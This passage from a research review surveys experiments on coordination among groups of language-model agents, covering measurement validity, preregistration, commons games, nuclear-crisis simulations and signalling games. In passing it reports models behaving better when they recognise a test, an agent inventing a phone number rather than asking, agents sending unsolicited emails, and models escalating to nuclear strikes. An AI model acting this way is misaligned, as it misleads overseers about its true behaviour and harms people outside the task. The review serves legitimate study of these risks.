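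Hammond and colleagues call the experiment a simple illustration that may not reflect real vehicles with complex sensors. To estimate propensity, researchers would need to sample models, instructions and pairings from actual use. Hammond and colleagues recommend studying how well tests match real deployments.

### What a measurement captures

Even an accurate count can mislead if people misunderstand what it counts. A measurement has construct validity if it measures the thing it is named after. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, November 2026), an experiment on successful coordination, shows this problem most clearly.

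In each run, four copies of one model were each given a short arithmetic task. Two of the tasks could be solved independently, and the other two were halves of a single calculation. In one run, one agent had to add up the digits of 659838 and another the digits of 861298. Both had to report the product of the two sums, 39 × 34 = 1326, but neither was given the other's number. All four agents could save and read notes in a store that their instructions presented as part of their own workspace. The agents were not told that other agents existed or that they shared the store.

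Abrahamsson and colleagues counted a run as "coordination" if any agent read a note whose current content another agent had written. By this measure, GPT-6 Astra coordinated in 50 of 50 runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 2 of 50, and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 0 of 100. These figures might be evidence that some models are much more cooperative than others.

However, a rate of zero is ambiguous. The agents may have declined to read one another's notes, had no notes to read, or looked before the notes arrived. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents with linked tasks never wrote anything down, so their partners had nothing to find. When the researchers placed the partner's result in the store beforehand, both agents gave the right answer in all 50 runs. Agents rarely declined to read notes that were available. Across both laboratories, a list of notes included another agent's entry in 501 runs, and an agent read such an entry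 in 493 of them.

Timing explained most of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour. Its agents looked in the store at the start, when it was empty, and usually looked again because their instructions ended with "check your workspace again before submitting". Without those words, coordination fell from 50 of 50 runs to 1 of 50. The results for the two models can be set out like the invented ones above:

| Runs with coordination, out of 50 | With the reminder | Without the reminder |
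|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 50 | 1 |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 2 | 1 |

The effect of the instruction depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 seldom wrote its result down, so looking a second time rarely turned up anything. This shows that a difference between models can depend on a few ordinary words, but it doesn't test Critch's claim, because the researchers changed an instruction and not an incentive.

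The measure can also count accidents as coordination. In a version with different wording, GPT-5 nano was counted as coordinating in 17 of 50 runs. Most of the reads behind this figure came from agents that had saved a note under a name such as "calc" and looked it up after another agent had overwritten it. When Abrahamsson and colleagues excluded cases where the reader had earlier saved its own note under the same name, the count fell from 17 runs to 2.

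The task text also made coordination easier by giving the agents a shared vocabulary. It called the two halves of the calculation C_A and C_B, or R_A and R_B, so an agent that needed C_A knew what to look for, and its partner had an obvious name to save it under. In the original laboratory, agents read another agent's note in 615 cases, 396 of which involved a name from the task text. Abrahamsson and colleagues treat this mainly as a limit on how far the results generalize. The shared names also affect what the count means, because an agent that looks up C_A may just be looking up a variable in its own task.

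To find out whether the notes made a difference, the researchers gave each agent a private store with identical instructions. With the reminder in place, both GPT-6 Astra agents gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs when the store was shared and in 0 of 50 when it was private. This comparison applies the test for interaction to a success, since the agents did far better together than they could separately. But the agents with linked tasks wrote notes in 50 of 50 runs whether the store was shared or private. They behaved like agents keeping notes for themselves, and the experiment gives no evidence that they meant to help anyone.

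Researchers studying coordination failure could also make the opposite mistake and read Gemini 3.7 Flash's zero as a refusal to cooperate. They might then try to change its motives, when having its agents write down their results would have been enough.

### Researchers' freedom to choose

All these details leave researchers many choices. Experiments with people cost enough to discourage endless variations, but another run with an AI agent may cost a few cents. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) warns that researchers can try many versions and publish the one that gives the expected result, without necessarily meaning to mislead anyone. If they test 20 prompts that have no real effect, each independently at the usual 5 per cent level, the chance that at least one will appear to work is 64 per cent.

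To show how much a researcher's choices can affect a result, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. She ran 2,430 versions of the experiment, varying factors such as the model, the instructions, the question and the treatment of extreme answers. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and in others the estimates moved strongly away from the number. A researcher could pick three models that happened to agree and present the finding as robust.

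In studies of conflict, the results also depend on the payoffs the researcher chooses. Suppose agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with a 40 per cent chance of another round after each one, and each agent rushes for ever once the other has rushed. With the usual payoffs, where a lone rusher gets 4, staying careful is the better choice because the chance of another round exceeds one third. If a lone rusher gets 5, that chance must be at least one half for staying careful to be worthwhile, so rushing is the better choice. Both versions are prisoner's dilemmas and a researcher could defend either, so a paper that reported only one could make the same agents look peaceful or dangerous.

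Researchers can also mislead themselves by using the results so far to decide when to stop. Suppose there is no real difference between two groups, and a researcher compares them after every 10 runs, up to 50, stopping as soon as the difference is significant at the 5 per cent level. The chance of a false positive rises from 5 to about 14 per cent.

Rules for handling unusable replies can have even larger effects. In the reworded version of the shared-memory experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrote a sentence before giving its answer in the required format. The software rejected these replies, which made all 50 runs invalid. With a more tolerant rule and the original wording, the same model had no invalid runs and coordinated in all 50. In one version, GPT-5.4 mini had 22 invalid runs out of 50 and coordinated in 7 of the remaining 28, or 25 per cent. The rate would be 14 per cent if the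 invalid runs counted as failures and 58 per cent if they counted as successes.

Vaccaro recommends preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they collect data. The practice spread through psychology after a large project in 2015 repeated published studies. Statistically significant results appeared in 97 per cent of the original studies but only 36 per cent of the repetitions. In her template for AI experiments, researchers list the exact version of each model, the full text of every prompt, the limits on computing, the rules for excluding replies, and how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Researchers may still explore their data if they label those findings as exploratory.

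A plan for a study of coordination failure should specify the payoffs, the benchmark for what the agents could jointly achieve, the number of runs, and which results would count against the hypothesis. For instance, a researcher who expects an agent-agnostic process could commit in advance to abandoning the claim if the choice of model changes the failure rate by more than 10 percentage points.

When experiments are cheap, researchers can get around preregistration by running the whole study privately, seeing the result and then registering a plan that is certain to succeed. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligoric and Shah, 2026) proposes registering a study for a later model, because researchers can't secretly tune a prompt to a model they can't yet use.

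As another safeguard, Abrahamsson and colleagues had two researchers from the same group build the experiment separately, without sharing code. At each stage, before seeing each other's results, the two exchanged digital fingerprints of their files, which would reveal any later change. They didn't completely follow the planned order, because the first researcher produced most of the original laboratory's data after seeing some early figures from the reworded version. The paper records this departure, which the fingerprints couldn't prevent, so readers can take it into account.

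A plan made in advance can also commit researchers to a poor measure. The second laboratory had settled on its analysis of the reworded experiment before anyone discovered that most of GPT-5 nano's apparent coordination came from overwritten notes. Abrahamsson and colleagues reported both the planned figure of 17 runs and the corrected figure of 2, so that readers could see the planned result and the size of its error.

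## What experiments with groups of AI agents have found

Some experiments put AI agents in mixed-motive settings, such as sharing a fish stock, and others give the agents a common goal. Nearly all use language models as agents, and most use copies of the same model for every role.

### Sharing a resource that can run out

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch and then discuss the results. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tonnes. If each agent takes 10 tonnes, the remaining 50 grow back to 100 and fishing can continue indefinitely. If each takes 12, only 40 are left. These grow to 80, the next catch leaves 20, and in the third month the lake holds 40 tonnes, which is too little for another catch of 60.

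Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, and all but the most powerful failed to sustain the resource. Even the best kept it going in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Communication was critical to the successes, and agents also did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they planned to. Most of the models that failed could not work out how their catch would affect the group later, so lack of understanding explains part of the result.

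Those models are now several generations old, but later work doesn't show steady improvement. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) concludes from earlier experiments that stronger reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation. It cites *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025), in which models trained to reason at length became free-riders in a public-goods game, where everyone benefits from a common fund whether or not they contribute. It also cites an experiment in which capable models failed to cooperate even when they would have lost nothing by helping.

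In their own experiment, four agents, all copies of one model, share an electricity reserve. Each agent needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night and has a surplus of 7.25 kWh during the day, which it can store for itself or give to the reserve. An agent that stores its whole surplus still needs 2.75 kWh a night from the reserve, so four such agents need 11 kWh in total. The reserve starts at 30 kWh and holds up to 60. Unlike a real battery, it regrows as a fish stock does, fastest when it is half full and not at all when it is empty.

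The agents can't communicate or see what the others did before. Their instructions tell each one to keep its own electricity supply going throughout the run. The instructions also warn that heavy use of the reserve can leave less for the group later, but they don't ask the agents to cooperate. An agent can use less of the reserve by reducing its own demand.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 in 180 runs of 24 rounds each, ten for each model in each of six conditions. In the four main conditions they changed only how fast the reserve regrows. The table shows how far the reserve was below the half-full level on average, as a fraction of that level:

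| Most the reserve can regrow in a round (the agents need 11 kWh) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

All three models kept the reserve healthy when it could regrow as much as they needed, so the instructions alone didn't cause them to drain it. When it couldn't regrow that much, all three overused it. In the harshest of the four conditions, 29 of 30 runs left the reserve practically empty. If we ignore wear on the reserve, the agents could have prevented this by saving 11 − 9.17 = 1.83 kWh a night between them, or less than half a kWh each. In these runs, more than 93 per cent of the electricity they had to take from the public grid came in the second half, after they had used up most of the reserve.

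Selfishness alone doesn't explain the result. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated roughly what purely self-interested agents would do if each valued the next round at a fixed fraction of the present one. Such agents would preserve the reserve at a fraction of 0.95, where service ten rounds later counts for 60 per cent of its value. At 0.90, where it counts for 35 per cent, they would drain the reserve about as badly as the language models did. The models therefore behaved like impatient agents, but the experiment can't show whether impatience was the cause. They may instead have misunderstood how the reserve regrows or failed to anticipate one another.

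This makes the depletion an uncertain example of a multipolar coordination failure. A better course was open to all four agents. If the other three drew only the 2.75 kWh they needed, one agent could have saved the reserve alone by cutting its own draw by two thirds, but it would have borne the whole loss while all four shared the benefit. But all four were copies of one model, so a developer could have fixed them all at once by teaching the model to plan further ahead.

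Giving the agents more time to reason helped only Gemini, whose shortfall in the harshest condition fell from 0.455 to 0.102. GPT's rose from 0.394 to 0.463 and Grok's from 0.576 to 0.581, but neither change was statistically significant. The agents couldn't talk, make agreements or punish overuse, so the experiment doesn't show whether the remedies that worked in GovSim would have worked here.

### Cooperation over generations

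Agents can also learn from the success of others. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of 12 agents play a donor game. In each round an agent could give some of its resources to a partner, and the partner received twice that amount. Giving made the group richer, but the giver benefited only if its generosity made other agents more generous to it later, so the agents received some information about how their partners had treated others.

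At the end of each generation, the richer half of the agents survived. New agents replaced the rest and saw the survivors' strategies before choosing their own. This selection could easily destroy cooperation, because an agent that gives nothing in a generous group may finish richest, and the new agents may then copy its strategy.

Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative and ended up much richer than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which in turn did better than groups of GPT-4o agents. Vallinder and Hughes then let agents spend some of their own resources to reduce another agent's. The Claude groups became richer still, but groups of the other two models did not benefit. Because this kind of punishment reduces both agents' resources, it helps only if agents punish those that give too little and the threat of punishment leads them to give more.

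The experiment is a useful counterexample to the idea that competition always selects for agents that care only about their own gain. But there were only a few runs, and groups of the same model developed differently from one run to the next. Each group contained copies of one model, so the experiment doesn't show whether generous Claude agents would have survived among less generous agents from other developers. All three models are long out of date. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues mention later work on social learning by Gupta and colleagues (2025), which found that cooperation in groups of language models depends on the norms they form.

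### Military crises and other high-stakes games

Clifton's version of the Flash War assumes that AI systems could be bad at bargaining in a crisis. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested something similar in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Eight agents running on the same model each governed a fictional nation for 14 simulated days. They chose from 27 actions, from negotiations to a nuclear strike, and a separate language model described the consequences. Each simulation began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis.

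All five models in the study escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to build up their weapons. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that was not trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, was the most violent. This suggests that ordinary safety training reduces the danger, although the other four models also escalated.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play rival leaders against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever chose to give in, and threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with a known,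 fixed end.

The deadline had the effect that game theory predicts for a game with a known last round. The models' refusal to give in also resembles the behaviour that makes commitment races dangerous. But neither study shows that the agents' incentives forced them to act this way. Neither gave the agents a table of payoffs, so we can't tell what they could have achieved together or which of their choices served the nations they represented. The models were also trained on many stories and histories in which crises lead to war, and they may have been reproducing that pattern.

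*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by using games with a known structure. It contains 2,009 scenarios that place the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, Chicken and similar games in dangerous situations. Across 15 leading models, the agents chose the action best for everyone in 62 per cent of cases. This figure can make joint outcomes look better than they are, because two agents that each choose that action independently 62 per cent of the time will both choose it in only 38 per cent of encounters.

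The models' choices also changed with the framing of the games and the order of the options, neither of which affects the payoffs. Interventions based on game theory raised the share of beneficial outcomes by up to 18 per cent. This is encouraging, but an average over several games combines different problems. An agent that rushes in a prisoner's dilemma may be serving its principal's interests, whereas rushing in a stag hunt with a trustworthy partner is a mistake.

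### Meeting an unfamiliar partner

Agents that share a goal can also fail to coordinate, as the two driving models with opposite traffic rules did. In zero-shot coordination, an agent coordinates with a partner it has never met or trained with. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine small problems, each designed to isolate one difficulty.

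They studied one of these, the cat-and-dog game, most closely. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, has to guess which it is. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal by turning a light on or leaving it off, which loses no points, or she can give up 5 points to remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal. She can also end the game for 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess for half a point.

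The light works perfectly if both players know what it means, but it could just as well mean "cat" as "dog". Suppose Alice thinks that Bob will read her signal correctly with probability *q*. If he guesses, signalling is worth

10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 10

on average. Removing the wall earns a certain 10 − 5 = 5 points, so the signal is better only if *q* exceeds three quarters. With a stranger, *q* should be about one half.

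Many models used the light anyway. When GPT-5.2 played both roles, it averaged 4.5 points and failed (scored zero or less) in 9 per cent of games. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 points and failed in 53 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro always used "light on" for a cat, so it did well when paired with itself. In one game with GPT-5.2, it acknowledged that there was no reason to prefer either meaning but still used the light to signal a cat, and GPT-5.2 interpreted the light as naturally meaning a dog.

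The agents did worse when Hayler and colleagues told them that they were playing with a copy of themselves. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in only about 5 per cent of cases, compared with about 75 per cent before. It seems to have acted as if its copy would settle on the same meaning, but its own choices weren't consistent enough for that to work.

In another version of the experiment, each model wrote a program in advance to play both roles. Hayler and colleagues then compared the scores when a program played with itself and when two separately written programs played together. The figures are averages for five models: GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2.

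| Game | One program in both roles | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| Ten rounds of a similar signalling game | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 |
| A small card game with two equally good codes | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Two vehicles passing in a narrow tunnel | −11.5 | −24.2 | −21.8 |

Abrahamsson and colleagues summarize the study as showing that leading agents coordinate well with copies of their own model but poorly with other models. The two signalling games support this on average, but the other two games do not. Results also vary between models. In the cat-and-dog game, programs that GPT-5.2 wrote separately averaged 9.5 points with each other and −3.0 with programs by other models. Programs by Claude Opus 4.5 did worse with each other, averaging −7.5, than with programs by other models, where they averaged 1.2. Each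 same-model average comes from only three pairs of programs, so a single mismatch changes it a lot.

The card game shows that separately developed agents sometimes find a common code. Its cards were labeled with numbers and its actions with letters, and the programs matched them in order, 1 with A and 2 with C. This earned them more than the 8 points that a cautious strategy guarantees. In the cat-and-dog game, matching in order led to disagreement because the programs ordered the actions differently. Some put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so they matched "cat" with "on". Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so they matched "cat" with "off".

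Hayler and colleagues also tested a remedy that independent developers could adopt without sharing anything else about their systems. They added a short instruction telling the agents to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention, such as a signal that could just as easily mean the opposite. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast then removed the wall every time and never failed. So did every pairing of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, though each pairing played only five games. Showing the agents examples of successful coordination in other games worked much less reliably.

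The text lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate in six of the nine problems and GPT-5.2's in five. But it also made the agents too cautious. In the ten-round signalling game, partners can try out a code in the early rounds and use it in the later ones. Without the text, Grok averaged 95.8 points and GPT-5.2 82.7. With it, both took the safe option in every round and got exactly 50. In a game where only one agent at a time should cross a fragile bridge, Grok agents with the text waited for each other more often, and their failure rate rose from 14 to 30 per cent. The text did little for the programs except in the cat-and-dog game and one other.

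Mistakes in the cat-and-dog game don't meet this report's third condition for a multipolar coordination failure, because Alice can get 5 points on her own by removing the wall, whatever code Bob has in mind. The narrow tunnel game comes closer to meeting it. A program that always goes first and one that always gives way both work with the right partner, but no change to one program guarantees that it will get past an unfamiliar partner. In real use, agents could often ask each other what they intend to do, but these games don't allow that.

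### Dividing knowledge between partners

*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much performance models lose when they have to solve a puzzle through conversation. It compares the score of one copy of a model on a complete puzzle with the score of two copies that each see only part of it. In a maze, for example, each copy sees some of the walls, and the two have to agree on a route by exchanging messages. The experiment covered 11 models, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each model attempted 32 kinds of puzzle 50 times in pairs, for a total of 17,600 conversations.

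On average, the pairs scored about 28 per cent lower than the single copy. The weakest models lost roughly half their score, and the loss shrank steadily with more capable models. The losses were largest on puzzles about routes and maps and smallest on puzzles about constraints, such as scheduling meetings. On the constraint puzzles, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents did better than a single copy.

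Sun and colleagues tested whether the loss came from the difficulty of merging two incomplete descriptions by giving both to one agent. That agent still got 93 to 99 per cent of the score it had achieved with the complete puzzle. Most of the loss, 80 to 86 per cent, arose only when two agents had to merge the descriptions together.

The transcripts show four common faults. Agents stated things that neither description supported, didn't ask for information they lacked, didn't combine the two descriptions before answering, or accepted an answer without checking it. In one street-map puzzle, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent swapped the rows and columns of its own map and so reported walls in the wrong places. Its partner corrected other coordinates but never questioned the walls, and the pair planned a route around obstacles that weren't there. About two thirds of the failed conversations contained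 more than one fault.

Sun and colleagues tested instructions aimed at these faults. The instructions told agents to give the source of every claim, ask a specific question early on, write out the combined information and rework the answer before finishing. Sun and colleagues report that this raised the pairs' scores by 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1 and recovered about 38 per cent of the loss, plus or minus 14 percentage points. Another comparison in the paper, across 31 of the puzzles, shows a gain of only 0.037, from 0.402 to 0.439. The instructions probably help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The average conversation became shorter, falling from 18.2 to 15.9 turns, so longer discussion doesn't explain the gain.

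Pairs of different models scored higher than the average of their members' separate ratings. Sun and colleagues rate GPT-5 at 0.93 and the much weaker GPT-4.1-nano at 0.35, an average of 0.64. Together the two models scored 0.71 or 0.76, depending on which began the conversation. The stronger agent made up for some of its partner's weakness, though the pair still did worse than GPT-5 alone. The researchers tested only three combinations of models, all of which included GPT-4.1-nano.

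These failures occurred within a team, where one owner could change both agents' instructions. They still matter for agents with different owners, which will also need to exchange information before they can reach an agreement. If two agents that share a goal misreport a map, two negotiators may also misunderstand an offer. Negotiators can also have reasons to hide information or lie, which make negotiation harder and which neither agent had in this experiment.

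### Which failures fade with stronger models

The experiments only partly support the expectation that better models will remove failures of understanding but not bad incentives:

| Setting | Effect of stronger models or more reasoning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Shared resources | The strongest model did best in GovSim, but more reasoning helped only one of three models in the energy experiment | Discussion, and considering what would happen if everyone did the same |
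| Generations of agents | Large differences between models, with no clear trend | Punishment, for one of three models |
| Military crises | Newer models still escalated | No fixed deadline, for GPT-5.2 |
| Unfamiliar partners | Mixed | A shared written rule |
| Divided knowledge | Losses shrink | Instructions to cite, ask, combine and check |

The clearest improvement is in conversations between agents that share a goal. A model that keeps track of a map and notices contradictions will make fewer of the errors that Sun and colleagues found, and their puzzles don't reward an agent for working against its partner.

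Greater ability helps less reliably when partners are unfamiliar. In the cat-and-dog game, two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, mostly removed the wall, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking used the light. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall in 6 to 11 per cent of cases, much less often than the older GPT-5.2. More reasoning had opposite effects on different models. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 to 0.9 points as Hayler and colleagues increased its reasoning effort, because it became more likely to imagine a convention that its partner didn't share. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low effort but did so in 74 per cent of cases at high effort.

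Results were more favourable in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), cited by Hayler and colleagues, found that teams of different models scored higher when the models were stronger. The best agents averaged around 15 points, compared with more than 20 for experienced people. These agents had software that helped them draw conclusions from the hints. This help, and a longer game in which to learn from a partner's moves, may explain why model strength was more useful in Hanabi than in a single round with a light.

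There is little sign that coordination failures are disappearing where agents' interests conflict. The newer models in Payne's simulation used nuclear weapons in nearly every game, while those in Rivera and colleagues' simulation rarely did. But the two simulations had different rules, scenarios and numbers of players, so this doesn't show that models have become more warlike. Agents in the energy experiment could not talk to each other, which also makes it hard to compare with GovSim. A fair comparison would require running old and new models under the same rules.

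Communication was critical to success in GovSim, yet most of the loss in *The Collaboration Tax* arose while agents were talking. These results are compatible because the agents used communication for different purposes. Agents in GovSim already saw the state of the lake, and talking helped them agree on how much to catch. The puzzle-solving agents in *The Collaboration Tax* already agreed on what they wanted, but had to pass on details without distorting them. Agents that negotiate for different principals will have to both reach agreement and convey details accurately.

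Remedies can also conflict. The written rule that made strangers reliable in a single round reduced their scores by up to half when they had ten rounds to learn each other's signals. A developer would therefore need to know whether its agents will meet their partners once or many times before deciding how cautious to make them.

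## Why laboratory results do not settle what happens in the world

The experiments described so far tested a limited number of models, mostly against copies of themselves, in short games with fixed rules. Researchers have several reasons to doubt that results about groups of AI agents have external validity, meaning that they also hold outside the conditions of the experiment. More funding or better experimental design could address some of these reasons.

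### Too many groups to test

Suppose ten models are on the market and agents meet in groups of five, which may include several copies of the same model. There are 2,002 possible line-ups. With twenty models there are 42,504. If each of the ten models can run with any of three sets of instructions, there are in effect 30 kinds of agent and 278,256 possible line-ups. An eleventh model would add 1,001 line-ups to the original 2,002, and nobody could have tested any of these before the new model's release.

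Testing pairs is much easier, because ten models form only 55 pairs, counting each model paired with itself. But results from pairs don't always hold for larger groups. A shared computer might handle the load from two agents but crash with three, so tests of pairs would never show the problem.

The obstacle is smaller than these totals suggest, because some line-ups are far more common than others. Suppose three of the ten models run 90 per cent of all agents. If agents meet at random, 59 per cent of groups of five will include only those models. These groups have 21 possible line-ups, which researchers could test first. The other 41 per cent of groups would be spread over 1,981 line-ups, most of them rare.

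The researcher who in 2024 proposed large experiments with populations of AI agents expects that computing costs will allow only a sparse sample of the possible starting conditions. Experimenters would then have to concentrate on the cases likely to be most informative and look for regularities that let them extrapolate to the rest. Critch's claim about agent-agnostic processes would be a very useful regularity, because if the choice of model hardly matters, a few combinations of models can represent all the others. But researchers would first have to test a fair number of combinations to find out whether he is right.

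### Failures too rare to appear

A failure that happens once in a million encounters will probably not appear in an experiment with a thousand runs. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent. For large *n* it is

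*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 3,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, if such agents met two million times a day, there would be 2,000 failures a day. To show that there will be no more than one a day on average, researchers would need six million clean runs. At five cents a run, this would cost $300,000 for one line-up, which a large laboratory could afford, but about $600 million for all 2,002 line-ups.

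This calculation is optimistic, because the runs may not be independent. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 30 scenarios repeated 100 times each, and the outcome depends almost entirely on the scenario. The runs then provide little more evidence than 30 independent runs would, and nearly 10 per cent of all scenarios could still lead to failure.

Researchers can find rare failures more efficiently by creating the conditions that make them likely, such as delayed messages or a partner that breaks its promises. They then need to know how often those conditions occur outside the laboratory, as with the driving models that had learned opposite rules. Suppose agents fail in 20 per cent of the runs in which a message arrives late, and never otherwise. If one encounter in 100,000 involves a late message, two million encounters a day will produce about four failures. The companies that operate the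 agents could estimate this rate before any failure occurred by counting late messages. The estimate would leave out failures caused by conditions that nobody had thought to test.

The acceptable failure rate depends on how much damage a failure would do. Four spoiled restaurant bookings a day hardly matter, but for a system that can start a war, one failure in a century would be too many. No feasible number of test runs could rule out a failure rate that low.

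### Results that go out of date

Even an accurate measurement of today's agents may not show whether the problem is growing or shrinking. Hammond and colleagues think miscoordination could fade while conflict and collusion get worse. If so, an experiment that counts all failures together can hide both trends.

Suppose today's agents fail in 20 of every 100 encounters, 15 times because they misunderstand each other and 5 times because one exploits the other. In the next generation, misunderstandings fall to 3 and exploitation rises to 12, so the total drops to 15. In the generation after that, misunderstandings fall to 1 but exploitation rises to 25, bringing the total to 26. Someone extrapolating from the first two totals would have expected a further drop.

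Counting the causes separately would have revealed the rise in exploitation one generation earlier. But this method works only for failures that current models can produce. If today's agents can't make credible commitments, for example, researchers will not see commitment races in experiments with them, even if later agents could enter such races.

The world in which agents operate is changing too. The 2024 proposal predicts that better models will make experiments more realistic but will also make society more complicated, as more and faster agents enter it. Its guess is that experiments will improve faster than society changes, at least in the near future, because many easy improvements remain.

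### Agents that recognise a test

Frontier models increasingly notice when they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that this mainly threatens tests of alignment, because a model may behave well only while it thinks someone is watching. Tests of ability are less affected, because an agent that completes a difficult task has shown that it can do so, whether or not it knew about the test.

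Experiments on coordination usually measure both ability, such as whether two agents can combine their halves of a map, and something closer to alignment, such as whether an agent breaks a promise when it could profit. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of alignment than of ability, because agents may behave better when they recognise the test. Suppose agents exploit their partners in 30 per cent of real encounters but in only 5 per cent of those they recognise as tests, and that they recognise 80 per cent of tests. The measured rate would then be 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 per cent, a third of the true figure.

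The error could also go the other way. The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, and a model that recognises it may give the textbook answer and rush, even if it would have kept an agreement in an ordinary business negotiation. One agent that recognises the test may be enough to change a group's result, because the others may follow its lead. If each of five agents independently recognises a test 30 per cent of the time, at least one will do so in 83 per cent of runs.

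Telling the agents about the test doesn't solve the problem. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent develop an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They told it that this was an evaluation, partly because hiding this from capable models is becoming impractical. They also told it that they would count how often it needed avoidable help. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up instead of asking. Kapoor and colleagues think their instructions may have encouraged this.

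### Changes that take years

In most versions of Critch's story, the Production Web takes years to displace people, but the energy experiment described earlier lasted 24 rounds. Suppose people's influence over a group of automated firms shrinks by half a per cent every week. They would lose 11 per cent of it in 24 weeks, which researchers could mistake for ordinary variation, and 93 per cent in ten years.

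Software can simulate ten years of trading quickly, but it can't speed up the courts, voters and customers who might respond. Their response is what Kulveit and Jedlička disagree about. If language models play the public in the simulation, the result will depend on how readily those models resist, and nobody knows whether real people would resist as much.

The 2024 proposal includes a partial answer. AI agents are much faster than people, so they will probably deal with one another far more often than with anyone else, and an experiment may need only occasional input from a simulated outside world. This is reasonable for something like the Flash War, which is over before people can intervene, but less suitable for the Production Web, where governments have years to act.

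Researchers could also run real agents for a long time. The agent in the App Store test cost $35 an hour while it waited for Apple's decision, until it found a way of checking that cost only $3 an hour. At these rates, running five such agents for a year would cost between about $130,000 and $1.5 million. A laboratory could pay that, but by the end of the year many users would have moved to newer models.

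### The conflict between realism and safety

Giving agents access to the internet, real money or accounts with real companies can make an experiment more realistic, but it also lets the agents do more harm. Kapoor and colleagues report that agents in AI Village, a project in which several agents pursue open-ended goals together, tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. The researchers kept their own agent on an isolated virtual computer and checked on it every day, and Apple's rules required a person to approve the app's release. They recommend having a second AI system watch the first and raise an alarm while there is still time to intervene.

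Precautions like these limit what researchers can learn about agents that might fight or collude. A monitor that stops every dangerous exchange also prevents researchers from seeing how it would have ended, but letting the exchange continue may harm people who never agreed to take part.

Keeping agents in a sealed environment can affect how safe they appear. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) compared 40 benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. Most of the benchmarks used sealed and restricted settings, and the realism of the setting systematically affected the results. Li and colleagues also ranked twelve models by safety on four of the benchmarks. The rankings agreed no more than they would by chance, with a Kendall's *W* of 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no overall agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

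Those four benchmarks covered harmful requests, malicious instructions hidden in data, and agents that break rules to reach a target. None tested failures between agents, but the result suggests that a ranking of models in coordination research may also depend on which test the researchers chose.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a 2026 call for research proposals, lists five requirements for better test environments:

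- **Scale:** they can hold a realistic number of agents with a suitable variety of tools and knowledge.
- **Fidelity:** they capture how frontier agents behave, and not just a rough approximation.
- **External validity:** they let researchers work out under which conditions of use a conclusion should and should not be trusted.
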